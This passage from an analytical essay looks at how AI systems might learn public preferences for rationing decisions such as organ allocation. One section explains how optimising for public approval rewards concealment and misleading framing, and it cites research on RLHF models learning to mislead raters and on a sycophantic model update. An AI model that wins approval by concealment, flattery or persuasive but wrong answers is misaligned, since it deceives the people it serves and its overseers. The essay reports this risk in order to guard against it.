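The result shows that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a target. It doesn't show that the target was the public's view, because no member of the public voted. The simulated citizens didn't discuss anything, although discussion is the main reason to hold an assembly. The researchers also shaped the votes by telling simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Six votes are also very few, because if the population splits 60 to 40 on a question, most of six randomly chosen people will side with the minority about 18% of the time, and the six will tie about 28% of the time.

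*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) builds equal influence into the objective. Each of N people controls 1/N of the probability and assigns it to the option she likes best. If two people prefer option A and one prefers option B, the system picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A utilitarian system that knew all three cared equally would always pick A.

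Equal influence kept an average of 97% of the greatest possible total benefit across 7,776 artificial cases, and 90% in a single case based on 50 real people's rankings. Those people were ranking pictures by their number of dots, so the 90% result provides little evidence about medicine. Caiata and colleagues treat equal influence as a source of legitimacy but did not ask anyone whether the results seemed legitimate. Lotteries did poorly in the surveys of parents and of people judging vaccine plans, so the public might well object to choosing a health policy by weighted lottery.

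### Leaving the choice to an accountable body

The last approach leaves the final decision to a committee or a minister. The system estimates the benefit W(x) and acceptance A(x) of many rules, discards any rule that scores lower than another on both, and passes on the rest. Suppose that 45% of people would accept a rule worth 1,000 QALYs, 62% would accept one worth 800, and 55% would accept one worth 700. The system discards the third rule because the second scores higher on both measures. The committee then chooses between the first two and has to defend its choice.

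*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a regulatory aim separate from giving a system the right objectives. This answers an objection that the other formulas do not address, that whoever sets the system's objectives may have no right to do so. Even if an AI company estimated everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still need permission to act on them.

The approach also fits what people say they want. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, of whom 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would likewise leave the decision to the doctor. They describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose a patient. In their proposal, a model trained on the surgeon's earlier judgments would predict what she would decide if she were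 rested and informed. If the prediction differed from her choice, she would have a reason to reconsider.

But the person in charge may just follow the system. One interviewee liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" because they could then follow its answer without guilt. The system also limits which rules a committee can choose from, since it may have compared thousands and shown only five. To reduce this risk, the committee could ask for rules that the system left out, or commission a second list from someone else.

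### Winning approval by framing or concealment

Any objective that rewards public acceptance also rewards getting it by means other than choosing acceptable rules, such as concealment. In the first example, the ambitious rule has a 40% chance of lasting because 60% of the time the public finds out and forces the hospital to drop it. If the system could keep the rule quiet and raise that chance to 94%, the expected benefit would be 940 + 18 = 958, compared with 750 for the moderate rule. Concealing the ambitious rule would then have the higher expected benefit, much as concealment did in Sidgwick's calculation.

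A designer can block this by estimating p(x) as if everybody already knew the rule. The same change works for a minimum acceptance level. But if the system writes the description that people judge, it can still gain approval by misleading them.

There is evidence that training on approval has this effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and later said that this may have contributed. Neither case involved rationing. Neither requires a system that intends to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns high ratings,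 and a persuasive wrong answer can be rated as highly as a correct one.

The weights that Freedman and colleagues estimated are less exposed to this risk, because the researchers wrote the questions and fixed the weights before the algorithm ran. The risk would return if a hospital updated the weights using patients' reactions to the system's own explanations. A committee that chooses from a menu faces the same risk, since the system may describe one option more attractively than another. A simple precaution is to have a critic of the rule write part of its description before anyone rates the rule.

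### Patients whom the majority disfavours

Weights learned from the public reflect its dislikes. In Freedman and colleagues' simulation, 70-year-old heavy drinkers lost matches because survey participants preferred other patients. If the researchers had included prison records, some participants would probably have given former prisoners lower priority. Keswani and colleagues found that some interviewees wanted serious crimes to count against a patient, while others thought this unfair or feared that it would add to existing biases. Averaging the two views would still give former prisoners a lower score.

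Requiring a minimum level of public acceptance doesn't protect an unpopular group if the survey counts everyone together. If 80% of the population would tolerate a rule but only 20% of disabled people would, the rule still meets a 60% minimum. A designer could instead require 60% support in every affected group, but this gives each group a veto. When livers are scarce, every rule disappoints somebody, so perhaps none would pass.

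Rights of the kind Ahn proposes protect minorities better because they don't depend on popularity, but the public may resent them. Voters who want prisoners at the bottom of the list will see a rule against this as imposed on them, so these rights would need the authority of a legislature or a court. A committee can also share the majority's prejudices, but a prisoner's lawyer can ask it for its reasons.

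### Approving a principle and rejecting the list

Some of the difficulty comes from asking people about one case at a time. Suppose a hospital has 100 kidneys to allocate and, for each one, asks a woman to choose between a younger and an older patient. She chooses the younger patient every time, because each young patient would gain more years. She also thinks that older people should get at least a fifth of all kidneys. Her answers don't reflect this second view, so a system that learned from them would give older patients nothing. She would reject that allocation, even though it matches every answer she gave.

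Flanigan and Si show that this is a general problem. Priorities such as proportionality and equal treatment concern the whole rule, so what they require in one case can depend on what happens in the others. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the researcher suspects people hold them. They suggest asking people about their priorities directly and letting them say they can't decide. In their simulations, allowing such answers considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

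Asking only about principles leads to the opposite mistake. People vote on a chatbot's principles before seeing what those principles imply, so the principles could fail in the same way as the quality-of-life rule in the triage study. A hospital would do better to show people the principle, some individual cases and the overall result, including how many patients of each age would get treatment, and let them revise all three.

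### What people would accept if they were informed

If uninformed people object to a good rule, a designer may want to use the opinion they would hold if they understood it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a version of this called "artificial improved democracy". A model would learn people's moral judgments from surveys, then predict what they would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. The idea comes partly from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

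Researchers can measure part of this by giving some participants more information than others and seeing how much their answers change. They can also vary the number of facts about each patient to find out when people become confused. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct people only by standards those people already accept. Most people agree that a judgment based on ignorance or racial prejudice is bad, even if they don't notice these influences on their own judgments.

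But someone has to decide which facts to provide and which reactions count as errors. A person who wants to save the heart patient might change her mind on hearing that the money would treat 200 other people, then change it back after meeting the patient's children. It is unclear whether the second change reflects a bias or a good reason. A designer who thinks the rule of rescue is irrational could classify every departure from the largest total benefit as confusion, and the views attributed to the "informed public" would then match the designer's own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly guard against this by asking whether participants themselves regard the new information as relevant.

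It would be safer to inform a real group of people and ask what they think than to predict it. Supporters and opponents of a rule could each choose some of the evidence, and patients who would lose under the rule could take part. The designer could then compare the group's conclusions with the model's predictions. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds after a short conversation, so predictions based on people's first answers could easily be wrong.

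Even an accurate prediction that informed people would accept a rule would not make the actual public accept it. If the public is furious, the hospital will still face protests and may have to withdraw the rule. The prediction gives officials a reason to explain the rule better and ask the public again, but it doesn't justify counting the protesters as supporters.
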